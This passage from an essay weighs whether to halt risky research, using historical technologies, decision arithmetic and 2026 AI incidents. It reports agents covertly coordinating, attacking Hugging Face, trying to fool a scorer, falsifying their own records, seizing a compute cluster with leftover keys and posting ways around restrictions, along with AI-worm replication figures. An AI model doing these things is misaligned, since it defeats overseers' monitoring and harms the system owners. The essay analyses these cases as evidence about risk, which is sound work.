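Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of such machines. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulator, a figure the researchers call an upper limit. Only copies as capable as Opus 4.6 could spread that fast. If every copy made one attempt every 50 minutes and succeeded 19 per cent of the time, as Qwen3.5 did, there would be about a dozen copies after twelve hours.

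Guan and colleagues came closer to measuring spread directly. They released their worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, each of which they had given common real-world flaws. The worm reached an average of 20.4 machines in about five generations, which is roughly the spread expected if each copy made 1.5 more. Many of these machines were too weak to run the model, so the copies on them sent their queries to stronger machines that the worm had also taken over. Finding and switching off a strong machine would at least interrupt the weaker ones that relied on it.

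An AI program would spread more slowly across household devices. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would still become about a million in two months if nobody interfered. Nobody could switch off all the copies from one central place, and many people never update the software on their television boxes.

Defenders can stop the spread without catching every copy. If each copy makes an average of 1.5 successors, preventing just over a third of those successors is enough to make the population shrink. Defenders can do this by fixing flaws, separating networks or finding copies sooner. An ordinary worm can't adapt to these defenses, but a capable one might find another way in and push the average back above one.

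## What hindsight shows about judging technologies

In his essay on self-replicating machines, Joy dismissed the first kind to arrive, self-replicating software, as a nuisance. Dertouzos could fairly have called this another case of people failing to foresee how a technology would develop.

In his MIT Technology Review column, he argues that inventors seldom foresee how their inventions will be used, and that people can't weigh the good against the harm even in hindsight. Neither claim implies that people can't foresee a particular hazard. For example, a chemist who doesn't know how customers will use a new solvent can still test whether it burns.

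Both claims would still matter if they were true, because anyone who stops research gives up benefits that nobody can list in advance.

### Adding up nuclear power

Nuclear medicine is a poor example among the three technologies that Dertouzos thought nobody could judge. Doctors use radioactive substances to find tumours and treat thyroid disease. This usually exposes patients to a small dose of radiation, but few people would doubt that the benefits outweigh the harm.

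Nuclear power is harder to judge, but *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates how many deaths it has prevented and caused. The paper uses estimates of about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity for coal, 2.8 for natural gas and 0.07 for nuclear power. A terawatt-hour is enough for about 100,000 American homes for a year. The paper assumes that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied all the nuclear electricity the world generated between 1971 and 2009, with coal providing about 95 per cent of it. On that assumption, nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900.

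The result depends heavily on how much coal would have been burned in place of nuclear power. If gas had replaced all the nuclear plants, the same death rates would put the number of deaths prevented at only about 180,000. The rates for fossil fuels could also be four times too high or too low. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticised the study, and Kharecha and Hansen denied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013) that they had assumed nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels.

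Later work has not settled whether building fewer nuclear reactors made people worse off. Countries built far fewer after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that the resulting air pollution has taken 318 million years of life. They warn readers not to take the number literally, and they decline to say whether the slowdown was harmful overall because they can't fully assess the expected harm from meltdowns.

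Alwadi, Alahmad and colleagues (2026), in *National analysis of cancer mortality and proximity to nuclear power plants*, found higher cancer death rates in American counties closer to nuclear plants, after adjusting for income, behaviour and health care. They attribute about 115,600 deaths between 2000 and 2018 to living near a plant, or roughly 6,100 a year. An MIT study, described in Power Technology's *Research suggests replacing nuclear power with fossil fuels could increase air pollution*, estimated that replacing every American nuclear plant with fossil fuels would cause 5,200 extra deaths from pollution in a single year. Taken at face value, the two studies together imply that nuclear power kills slightly more Americans than it saves.

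The cancer estimate is probably much too high. Alwadi and colleagues had no measurements of radiation, studied whole counties instead of individual people, and say that they can't establish a cause. Reactors in normal operation expose people nearby to far less radiation than natural sources do, so something else about those counties may explain the pattern. If so, nuclear power has almost certainly saved lives wherever it replaced coal. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power caused about 1,500 deaths in the United States between 1971 and 2009. Dertouzos had a point, because more than seventy years after a reactor first supplied an electricity grid, published estimates of the harm in one well-studied country still differ by a factor of more than seventy.

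### Adding up cars

*Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that motor vehicles have killed 60 to 80 million people since their invention, about as many as the two world wars. The count covers crashes, air pollution from traffic and some lead poisoning. Today motor vehicles cause one in 34 deaths.

Miner and colleagues left out the benefits on purpose, so their total can't show whether cars have been good on balance. A full account would also have to include the patients who reached hospital in time because of cars and the people horses would have killed if cars hadn't replaced them.

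Even a full account of a technology's harms and benefits wouldn't settle whether the benefits justify the harms. At today's rate, motor vehicles kill about 200 people a year in an average population of a million. If each victim loses forty years, that is 8,000 years of life. If vehicles also save everyone in that population half an hour a day, they save about 21,000 years of people's time every year, more than twice the years lost. Plenty of people would still deny that any number of saved half-hours makes up for the death of a child. The harm also falls on people who get little in return. In 2019, 43 per cent of those killed in crashes were walking, cycling or using something like a wheelchair.

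Dertouzos was therefore right that hindsight doesn't produce a verdict on cars that everyone must accept, but he went too far in writing that our ability to assess consequences is "not even helped by hindsight". Calculations like these show which harms are large and which alternatives are worse. On Kharecha and Hansen's figures, coal kills nearly 400 times as many people as nuclear power for the same electricity, and a government can act on that without deciding what electricity is worth. But such calculations can't determine how many deaths a convenience is worth, or how to share out the harm fairly.

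Kharecha and Hansen also excluded deaths that might result from the spread of material for nuclear weapons. Nobody can count those deaths, but a single nuclear war could outweigh everything they did include.

### Forecasts that failed

There is much historical evidence for the claim about uses. In July 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told readers of *Collier's* that uranium-235 would soon heat and light their homes. He predicted that a power plant the size of a typewriter would run the family car, that most people would prefer a family rocket, and that class, cities and nations would disappear. Langer admitted that nobody had worked any of this out, but wrote that "the difficulties are difficulties of detail". Brown and Duguid, who tell the story, add that in 1974 experts still expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end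 of the century; it had about 100.

This suggests that engineers cannot be relied on to foresee even what their machines will be able to do. Yet the same people judged the danger much better. Langer himself worried about uranium-235 reaching "eccentrics and criminals". Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, three years before anyone produced such a reaction. Oppenheimer, who knew the danger as well as anybody, also wrote in 1945 that nuclear units would not run cars or aeroplanes.

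The danger of nuclear energy was easier to foresee than its use in cars because the danger followed from a physical property of uranium, which releases an enormous amount of energy when its atoms split. Whether anyone would put a reactor in a car depended on the weight of the shielding, the price of petrol, the law and whether neighbours would object.

Some forecasts of danger depend on what people will do, and those can fail as badly as Langer's forecast about rockets. Brown and Duguid treat Malthus's 256-fold growth in population as a prediction, which is a little unfair, because he argued that hunger and misery would stop the growth long before that. He expected food production to grow only ninefold over the same two centuries. His forecast still failed. Population grew sixfold, so even a ninefold increase in food would have left 50% more for each person. Malthus had assumed that only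 hardship would stop people from having as many children as they could feed.

A false alarm can also do harm. Malthus's reasoning helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain, and Brown and Duguid quote the economist Amartya Sen's remark that it "has much blood on its hands".

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and public-health scientists objected before leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The following year, five workers died after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before anyone noticed.

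In 1926, a government committee found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, although it recommended further study. Henderson turned out to be right. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s and finished for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Within about a decade of developing leaded gasoline, Midgley also led the work that produced chlorofluorocarbons, the coolants that damage the ozone layer. Scientists already knew how lead harmed people, but nobody saw the danger of the coolants until 1974 because nobody had worked out the chemistry by which they destroyed ozone. A hazard is much easier to foresee when its mechanism is already familiar. That is true of Joy's engineered plague, since how diseases spread is well understood, but not of his robot species.

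People also recognised the danger of cars early. *The cumulative death toll of global cultures of automobility* notes that city dwellers, safety campaigners and the parents of dead children fought against crashes in the early twentieth century, before people came to regard them as unavoidable.

Examples like these prove only that correct early warnings are possible. It is easy to find Henderson by starting from a known disaster and looking for someone who predicted it, but people who warned against harmless things are much harder to find because nobody remembers them. Some warnings also fail to come true because people act on them. Programmers spent years fixing software that could not handle the year 2000, little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that there had never been a problem. Brown and Duguid thought Joy's warning might help prevent what he predicted, and hoped it would.

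### Collingridge's dilemma

Henderson's prediction is an example of a general problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example of early ignorance is a British royal commission from the first years of motoring, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

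Banning leaded petrol in 1925 would have cost little, since few pumps sold it, but nobody could measure the harm it did to the public. By the 1970s scientists had good evidence of it, but refineries and millions of engines depended on lead.

Nuclear power shows what can happen when people act late. After Chernobyl, democracies found it fairly easy to stop building reactors but much harder to do without the ones they had. Halting construction left them with older and more dangerous reactors. Makarin and colleagues found that operators kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates to meet electricity demand, and that such plants are more likely to have accidents.

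Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to choose technologies that they could easily correct later and to be wary of those they could not. By that standard, a machine that copies itself in the wild would be close to the worst choice. A government can order refineries to stop adding lead to gasoline, but it could not stop self-replicating machines that way, because no manufacturer would be producing the copies.

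### Why the past looks predictable

People who know how an event turned out are bad judges of how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. He did not tell one group what had happened, and he told each of the other groups that a different outcome was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

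People who did not know the ending gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning on average, compared with 57 per cent among those who had read that the British won. The other endings, including the false ones, had a similar effect. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the outcome they had read about as more likely than uninformed people did, and seem not to have noticed that knowing it had influenced them.

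This *hindsight bias* supports Dertouzos's claim about uses, because the past was even harder to foresee than it looks now. Langer's rockets seem sillier today than they did in 1940, and Henderson's warning seems more obvious. The bias also makes it too easy to mock Dertouzos for failing to foresee the methods that later made machines capable.

### A record that only survivors can read

Dertouzos trusted people to steer by reason, feeling and faith partly because these had "guided human actions for thousands of years". Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence for this view, because nobody would be here to assess the record if humanity had died out.

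Joy quotes a passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagines many planets whose inhabitants discover science. Some set limits and survive, while others perish. Suppose the chance of self-destruction is 1 per cent a century on 1,000 planets and 50 per cent on another 1,000. After ten centuries, people survive on about 904 of the safer planets and one of the dangerous ones. Historians on that dangerous planet have the same record of ten centuries without a catastrophe as historians on the 904 safer ones.

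Since 904 of the 905 surviving planets are safe, a survivor can reasonably feel reassured if they know that there are many planets of both kinds and have no idea which one they are on. But people on Earth have only one planet to study, and anyone able to read its record will find no catastrophe in it, whether the planet has been safe or lucky. Philosophers still disagree about how much a survivor in this position can conclude.

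Survival is unreliable evidence of safety only when the disaster would have left no witnesses. Car crashes and reactor accidents leave plenty, so their records are a fair guide to the risk. For extinction, near misses and calculations are better evidence than survival. The first atomic test did not set fire to the atmosphere, but if it had, nobody would have survived to report it. Teller's later work on the physics is a better reason to think the danger was never real.

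A short record is weak evidence of safety even when a disaster would leave witnesses. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty-one years since Nagasaki. If the true risk were 3.6 per cent a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of going that long without one being used. At that rate, the chance of another century without nuclear war would be less than 3 per cent.

### The forecasts of 2000

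Written forecasts reduce hindsight bias because nobody can quietly revise them, but whether a forecast looks right can still depend on when it is judged. In the 1990s pundits expected the internet to free people from the office. Brown and Duguid judged this forecast a failure because the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999. Twenty years later millions of people were working from home, though mostly for an employer.

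The robotics experts whose poll came out at zero were attending an MIT conference called Humanoids 2000. Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, was modest there about his own foresight. He said that people were "probably completely wrong" about how they would be using robots in twenty years (MIT News, *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future*, 2000). In *People are Morphing into Machines* (2000), Brooks also argued that robots would never take over because people would by then have merged with machines, leaving no ordinary humans to overthrow. If other experts at the conference thought the same, their zero is less comforting than it sounds. Moravec, in *Robots*, was one of the few to predict dates for particular products.

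| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joy: circuits made of single molecules will mature and become "enormously lucrative" | 2010 | Wrong. They are still mostly laboratory devices. |
| Joy: the breakthrough to assemblers is "quite likely" | 2020 | It did not happen. |
| Joy: an intelligent robot will be possible | 2030 | Not yet due. |
| Kurzweil: engineered biological viruses are "not far behind" computer viruses | No date | Right. Scientists made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. |
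| Kurzweil: self-replicating nanotechnology will be feasible in the 2020s | End of 2029 | Not yet due, and nobody appears close. |
| Moravec: a small robot vacuum cleaner will map a home, plan its routes and recharge itself | 2010 | Right, and on time. |
| Moravec: robots will be developing towards general use | 2020 | Late. Most robots still do a narrow range of jobs. |
| Dertouzos: the technologies that would make computers intelligent are not on the research horizon | True in 2000 | Wrong. Researchers already had neural networks that learned from data. |
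| Brown and Duguid: learning and common sense will lie beyond robots "for a long time to come" | No date | Right about conversation for some twenty years, then wrong. Common sense is still uneven. |
| Humanoids 2000 experts: no possibility that robots will eventually displace people | No date | It has not happened, but "eventually" never falls due. |

Joy misjudged every technology that required building small machines. Dertouzos was wrong about software, though his error is easier to see now than it was then. Most AI researchers in 2000 had little interest in neural networks, which journals described alongside many other methods. To judge software correctly, Dertouzos would have had to know which published ideas would work on much larger computers.

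Brown and Duguid made the most interesting mistake. They wrote that artificial life would remain a metaphor, and no threat to society, at least until machines could do things like debate, survive a committee meeting or agree among themselves, which they evidently thought was very far off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already conferring with one another. Software reached that stage well before robots. An expert interviewed in Nautilus' *Are humanoid robots the end of human work* says robots still can't tie a shoelace or chop vegetables.

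Nobody in the dispute predicted that kind of incident. Kurzweil came closest with his remarks to Dertouzos about computer viruses. He identified the right kind of hazard without knowing what form it would take, much as Einstein did in 1939.

Of the forecasts still open, Joy's forecast of an intelligent robot is the most likely to come true. He said only that one would be possible by 2030, and artificial intelligence is advancing faster than robot hardware. Kurzweil's forecast of nanotechnology has three years left and would need a breakthrough that chemists have been unable to make in the past twenty-six years.

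## Whether to act before there is evidence

Governments and laboratories have to decide what to do before they know which of the forecasts made in 2000 will come true. Joy wanted to stop research in advance, while Dertouzos, in his MIT Technology Review column, wanted to continue it and be ready to stop. Which policy is better depends largely on whether a warning would come in time, and how likely that must be to justify continuing can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

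### When waiting beats stopping

The comparison needs four quantities:

- D is the cost of stopping, in lost cures, wealth and knowledge.
- L is the cost of a catastrophe.
- p is the chance that the research is dangerous, meaning that it will end in catastrophe unless people stop it.
- q is the chance that, if the research is dangerous, a warning leads to a stop in time.

Anyone who stops now pays D for certain. Anyone who waits pays nothing if the research turns out to be harmless. If it is dangerous, they pay D when the warning works and L when it doesn't. Waiting is therefore better on average when

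p[qD + (1 − q)L] < D

Suppose stopping the research does 1 unit of harm (D = 1), a catastrophe does 100 (L = 100), and there is a 5 per cent chance that the research is dangerous. With no chance of a warning, waiting does 5 units of harm on average. This falls to 0.05 if people would always catch the danger and stop in time. Dertouzos's policy does less harm on average than stopping now only if q, the probability that they would do so, is above about 0.81.

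The table gives the value that q must exceed under other assumptions, with D still at 1. A zero means that waiting is better even if warnings hardly ever work.

| Chance that the research is dangerous | L = 20 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The formula assumes that stopping removes the danger completely. If a stop at any time removes only half of the expected harm, the effect is the same as halving L, and the break-even point in the main example falls from 0.81 to 0.61. If it removes a fifth or less, waiting is always better. Someone who agrees with Joy about the danger can therefore still oppose a halt because they think it would mostly fail.

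The formula also assumes that stopping later would cause the same losses as stopping now. Collingridge would expect greater losses later, since people come to depend on a technology. But if the losses were five times as large, the break-even point would rise only to 0.84.

False alarms matter more, and the formula ignores them. Dertouzos wavered between stopping once there was real evidence and stopping once danger was imminent. Suppose the earlier trigger catches 95 per cent of real dangers but has a 50 per cent chance of halting harmless research. Its average loss is then about 0.77, slightly lower than that of stopping now. If the later trigger has only a 5 per cent chance of halting harmless research but catches just 60 per cent of real dangers, its average loss is about 2.1, twice that of stopping now. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that one of Dertouzos's triggers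 can be better than Joy's proposal to stop now while the other is worse.

### The precautionary principle

Many treaties and laws deal with uncertain harm through the *precautionary principle*, which has a weak form and a strong one. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone disputes this. Dertouzos could have accepted it, because he asked for some evidence, not certainty.

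The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, comes close to this form. On the strictest reading of the principle, nobody may carry on a possibly harmful activity until they have shown it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence applies the same rule to a single technology.

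The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including precautions, because each might cause serious harm. Keeping a new drug off the market protects people from its side effects, but some patients may die without it. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems useful as a guide only because people notice some risks, usually the vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook the others.

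Sunstein's objection is a very good one against using the precautionary principle for ordinary hazards. It is weaker when the harms of acting and not acting are very unequal, and Sunstein later defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued for choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only if nobody has reliable probabilities, some options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk.

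AI arguably meets all of Gardiner's conditions except the last. People with incurable diseases care a great deal about what research might give them, as More objected in response to Joy. A halt might also have a catastrophic worst case, such as a plague that better AI would have helped doctors stop. If so, comparing worst outcomes doesn't settle whether to halt, and people must again ask how likely each one is.

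### Keeping options open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason for caution that doesn't depend on fearing the worst. They considered a government choosing whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. If the government preserves the land, it can still develop it later, but it can't undo development.

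Suppose a dam would earn 60 but flood a valley. There is an even chance that the valley contains something worth 100, such as a plant with medical uses, and otherwise it contains nothing of value. Building the dam now gains 10 on average, which is the 60 it earns minus an average loss of 50. But suppose botanists can survey the valley in a year, and the delay would reduce the dam's earnings to 55. If the government waits, it builds only if the valley turns out to be worthless, so it gains 55 half the time and nothing the other half, or 27.5 on average. That is nearly three times the gain from building now. Economists call the value of being able to choose later, with better information, *option value*.

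In this example, waiting means not building, whereas for Dertouzos it meant continuing the research. Option value therefore tends to favour Joy's side, because people can restart halted research but can't recover from extinction.

This argument favours a pause only if people learn something during it. If nobody surveys the valley, the government loses 5 by waiting and knows no more than before. Relinquishment limits the pursuit of knowledge, so it gives up much of the benefit of learning, while Amodei's proposal to slow down and study existing models is designed to get it. A pause also causes irreversible harm, such as the deaths of people whose cure comes a year late.

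### Tiny chances of vast harm

In the last column of the table, even a 1 per cent chance of danger makes waiting a poor choice unless warnings are very reliable. With a larger L, the same is true even when the chance is tiny. If the chance is one in a billion and the catastrophe is a trillion times as bad as stopping, waiting is the better choice only if warnings work at least 999 times in a thousand. This method would let someone demand a halt to nearly anything by describing a terrible enough disaster.

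Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute to study the dangers of AI, named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet a good bet on average.

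The simplest reply is that people who warn about AI don't think the chance of disaster is tiny. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He may be wrong, but someone who disagrees has to argue that the chance is much lower, not just point out that the stakes are high.

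Speculation that AI research could lead to dangerous self-replicating machines can also be offset by speculation that stopping it would do harm. For example, stopping might prevent the one invention that could have saved humanity from an asteroid. If nobody has evidence for either possibility, neither is a reason to act.

Ignoring every chance below some cut-off is less satisfactory. A laboratory could run a thousand experiments, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, and dismiss each as negligible, although together they would carry a risk of about 1 per cent.

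Pascal's mugging is a more serious problem for those who count all the people who might ever live, because they can make L almost as large as they like. For someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today, L is large but limited.

### Estimates that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates of the probability, p, rather than the loss, L. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) discusses a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on short-range questions, gave 0.38 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with little success.

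When L is 100, that disagreement changes the answer. Waiting is always better at 0.38 per cent, but at 3 per cent it is better only if q exceeds about 0.67. Nobody can identify the better forecasters from their records, because success at predicting next year's elections is little evidence of skill at predicting something that can happen only once. It would also take thousands of comparable forecasts to tell whether someone who says one in a thousand is right or should have said one in ten thousand.

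Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't treat any of these figures as a measurement. But a government that lets the research continue is still relying on p being low, even if it never names a figure. If L is 100 and there is an even chance of stopping in time, continuing makes sense only if p is below about 2 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help at any p, which is good advice for choosing among such measures but doesn't settle whether to stop.

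### Checking whether a bomb could burn the air

Sometimes people can replace a guess with a calculation. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a small group of physicists at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. The energy from fusion would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this impossible.

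Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), which they finished a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger, the fire goes out. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses much more easily than it probably does, and the losses were still at least 1.6 times the energy gained at every temperature.

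Joy's figure of three in a million has a weaker basis. It comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. In her account, it was the largest risk that Compton would accept. The 1946 report contains no such probability.

The physicists did what Dertouzos recommended by finding out whether a danger had any basis beyond imagination, and they did it without setting off a bomb. Checking took a few people some time and put nobody in danger, so it was better than either giving up the bomb out of fear or waiting for a sign of trouble. They could do it because they already knew most of the relevant physics.

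They could still have been wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would do almost nothing, added to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

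Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what such mistakes imply in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The total risk is the sum of two terms. The first is the risk if the argument is right, multiplied by the chance that it is right. The second is the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw in their reasoning, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The second term is then one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. Most of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, which a more precise calculation would not reduce.

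A second argument helps much more if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Ord and his colleagues discuss fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think it couldn't, and they could also point out that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years.

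Nobody has an equation for AI like the one that compared heating with cooling. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made the models safe or only taught them to pass the tests.

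People can learn more about q, the chance that a warning works. A warning works only if a sign of danger appears, someone notices it, and the people in charge then stop. Even if each step has a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all three is only 73 per cent, which is too low for waiting to be the better choice in the main example. The events of 2026 are evidence about each step.

### The Hugging Face incident

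In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back hidden data as proof. About a third of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying anyway, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Some of the stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI. The three found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another, had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging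 Face.

The agents' attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring software worked, although early reports suggested that they were after the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any of their tasks. But they believed that the software would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on any such check. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

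The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all of it small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, but investigators rely on the same records. There were also far too many transcripts for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

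People were slow to notice what the agents were doing. The agents set up their message board on July 8 and were attacking Hugging Face by July 11. Most of them stopped suddenly on July 12, and 80,000 Hours reports that nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on July 19, after agents from a separate test had used keys left behind by the first group to gain control of an OpenAI computing cluster. Independent researchers later found that OpenAI agents had made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June to share answers and ways around their restrictions, so anyone watching closely could have had a warning weeks earlier.

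### How much the incident proves

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, calls the attack a warning shot and evidence that people are losing control of AI agents. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, expects much worse if progress continues at this pace, and thinks Anthropic has avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. LeCun blames badly designed containment. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, remains more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another than about AI killing everyone.

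A disagreement like this is partly about how surprising the incident would be if AI were not dangerous. Suppose someone starts with a p of 5 per cent. If they think such an attack was twice as likely if AI research leads to catastrophe as if it doesn't, p should rise to about 9.5 per cent, and q then has to exceed 0.90 for waiting to be the better choice. If they think any badly contained agent would have done much the same in either case, so that the attack was only a tenth more likely if AI research leads to catastrophe, p rises only to about 5.5 per cent.

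LeCun's explanation is a good reason not to raise p very far. But it also lowers q, because it means one of the world's leading AI companies built poor containment and didn't notice when it failed.

OpenAI slowed down afterwards. On August 7 it said it had paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, after testing the model's hacking ability, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The newsletter's headline says the model crossed a "critical" threshold, so this is a case of a company following a trigger rule. On August 18 OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, X-Risk Daily reported on August 21. By August 26 its largest planned training run was on hold.

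OpenAI deserves some credit for pausing after an undeniable incident, though the pause was short, since GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation that month, accused the company of recklessly continuing its tests after it discovered that the testing environment was compromised. Waiting for an undeniable incident before stopping may be too late if the first one is the catastrophe.

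### Whether anyone would notice

Anthropic also found an incident long after it happened. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed another case from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found its transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That result is reassuring, but the company should have started with a search that large.

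The delay matters because people had been using the absence of incidents as evidence of safety. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks with no known major incident. But an early version of the same model had already broken into someone's system during a test, and neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it.

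By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways its assessment might be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, dangerous behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger, and models might recognise tests more often than anyone realises.

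In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

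This criticism is more worrying than a higher estimate would have been. If models are safe because they are weak, that reason for reassurance disappears as they improve, which is when people most need a method that can detect the change. Ord and his colleagues' formula indicates the size of the problem. Suppose a company calculates a one-in-a-million risk, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its methods can't detect danger, in which case the real risk is 5 per cent. The overall risk is then about one in two hundred, or 5,000 times the company's figure.

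Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Cotra thinks outside evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, because companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. More published evidence would make q easier to judge and would make it harder for a company to overlook or explain away the sign it had promised to stop for.

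### A threshold met in advance

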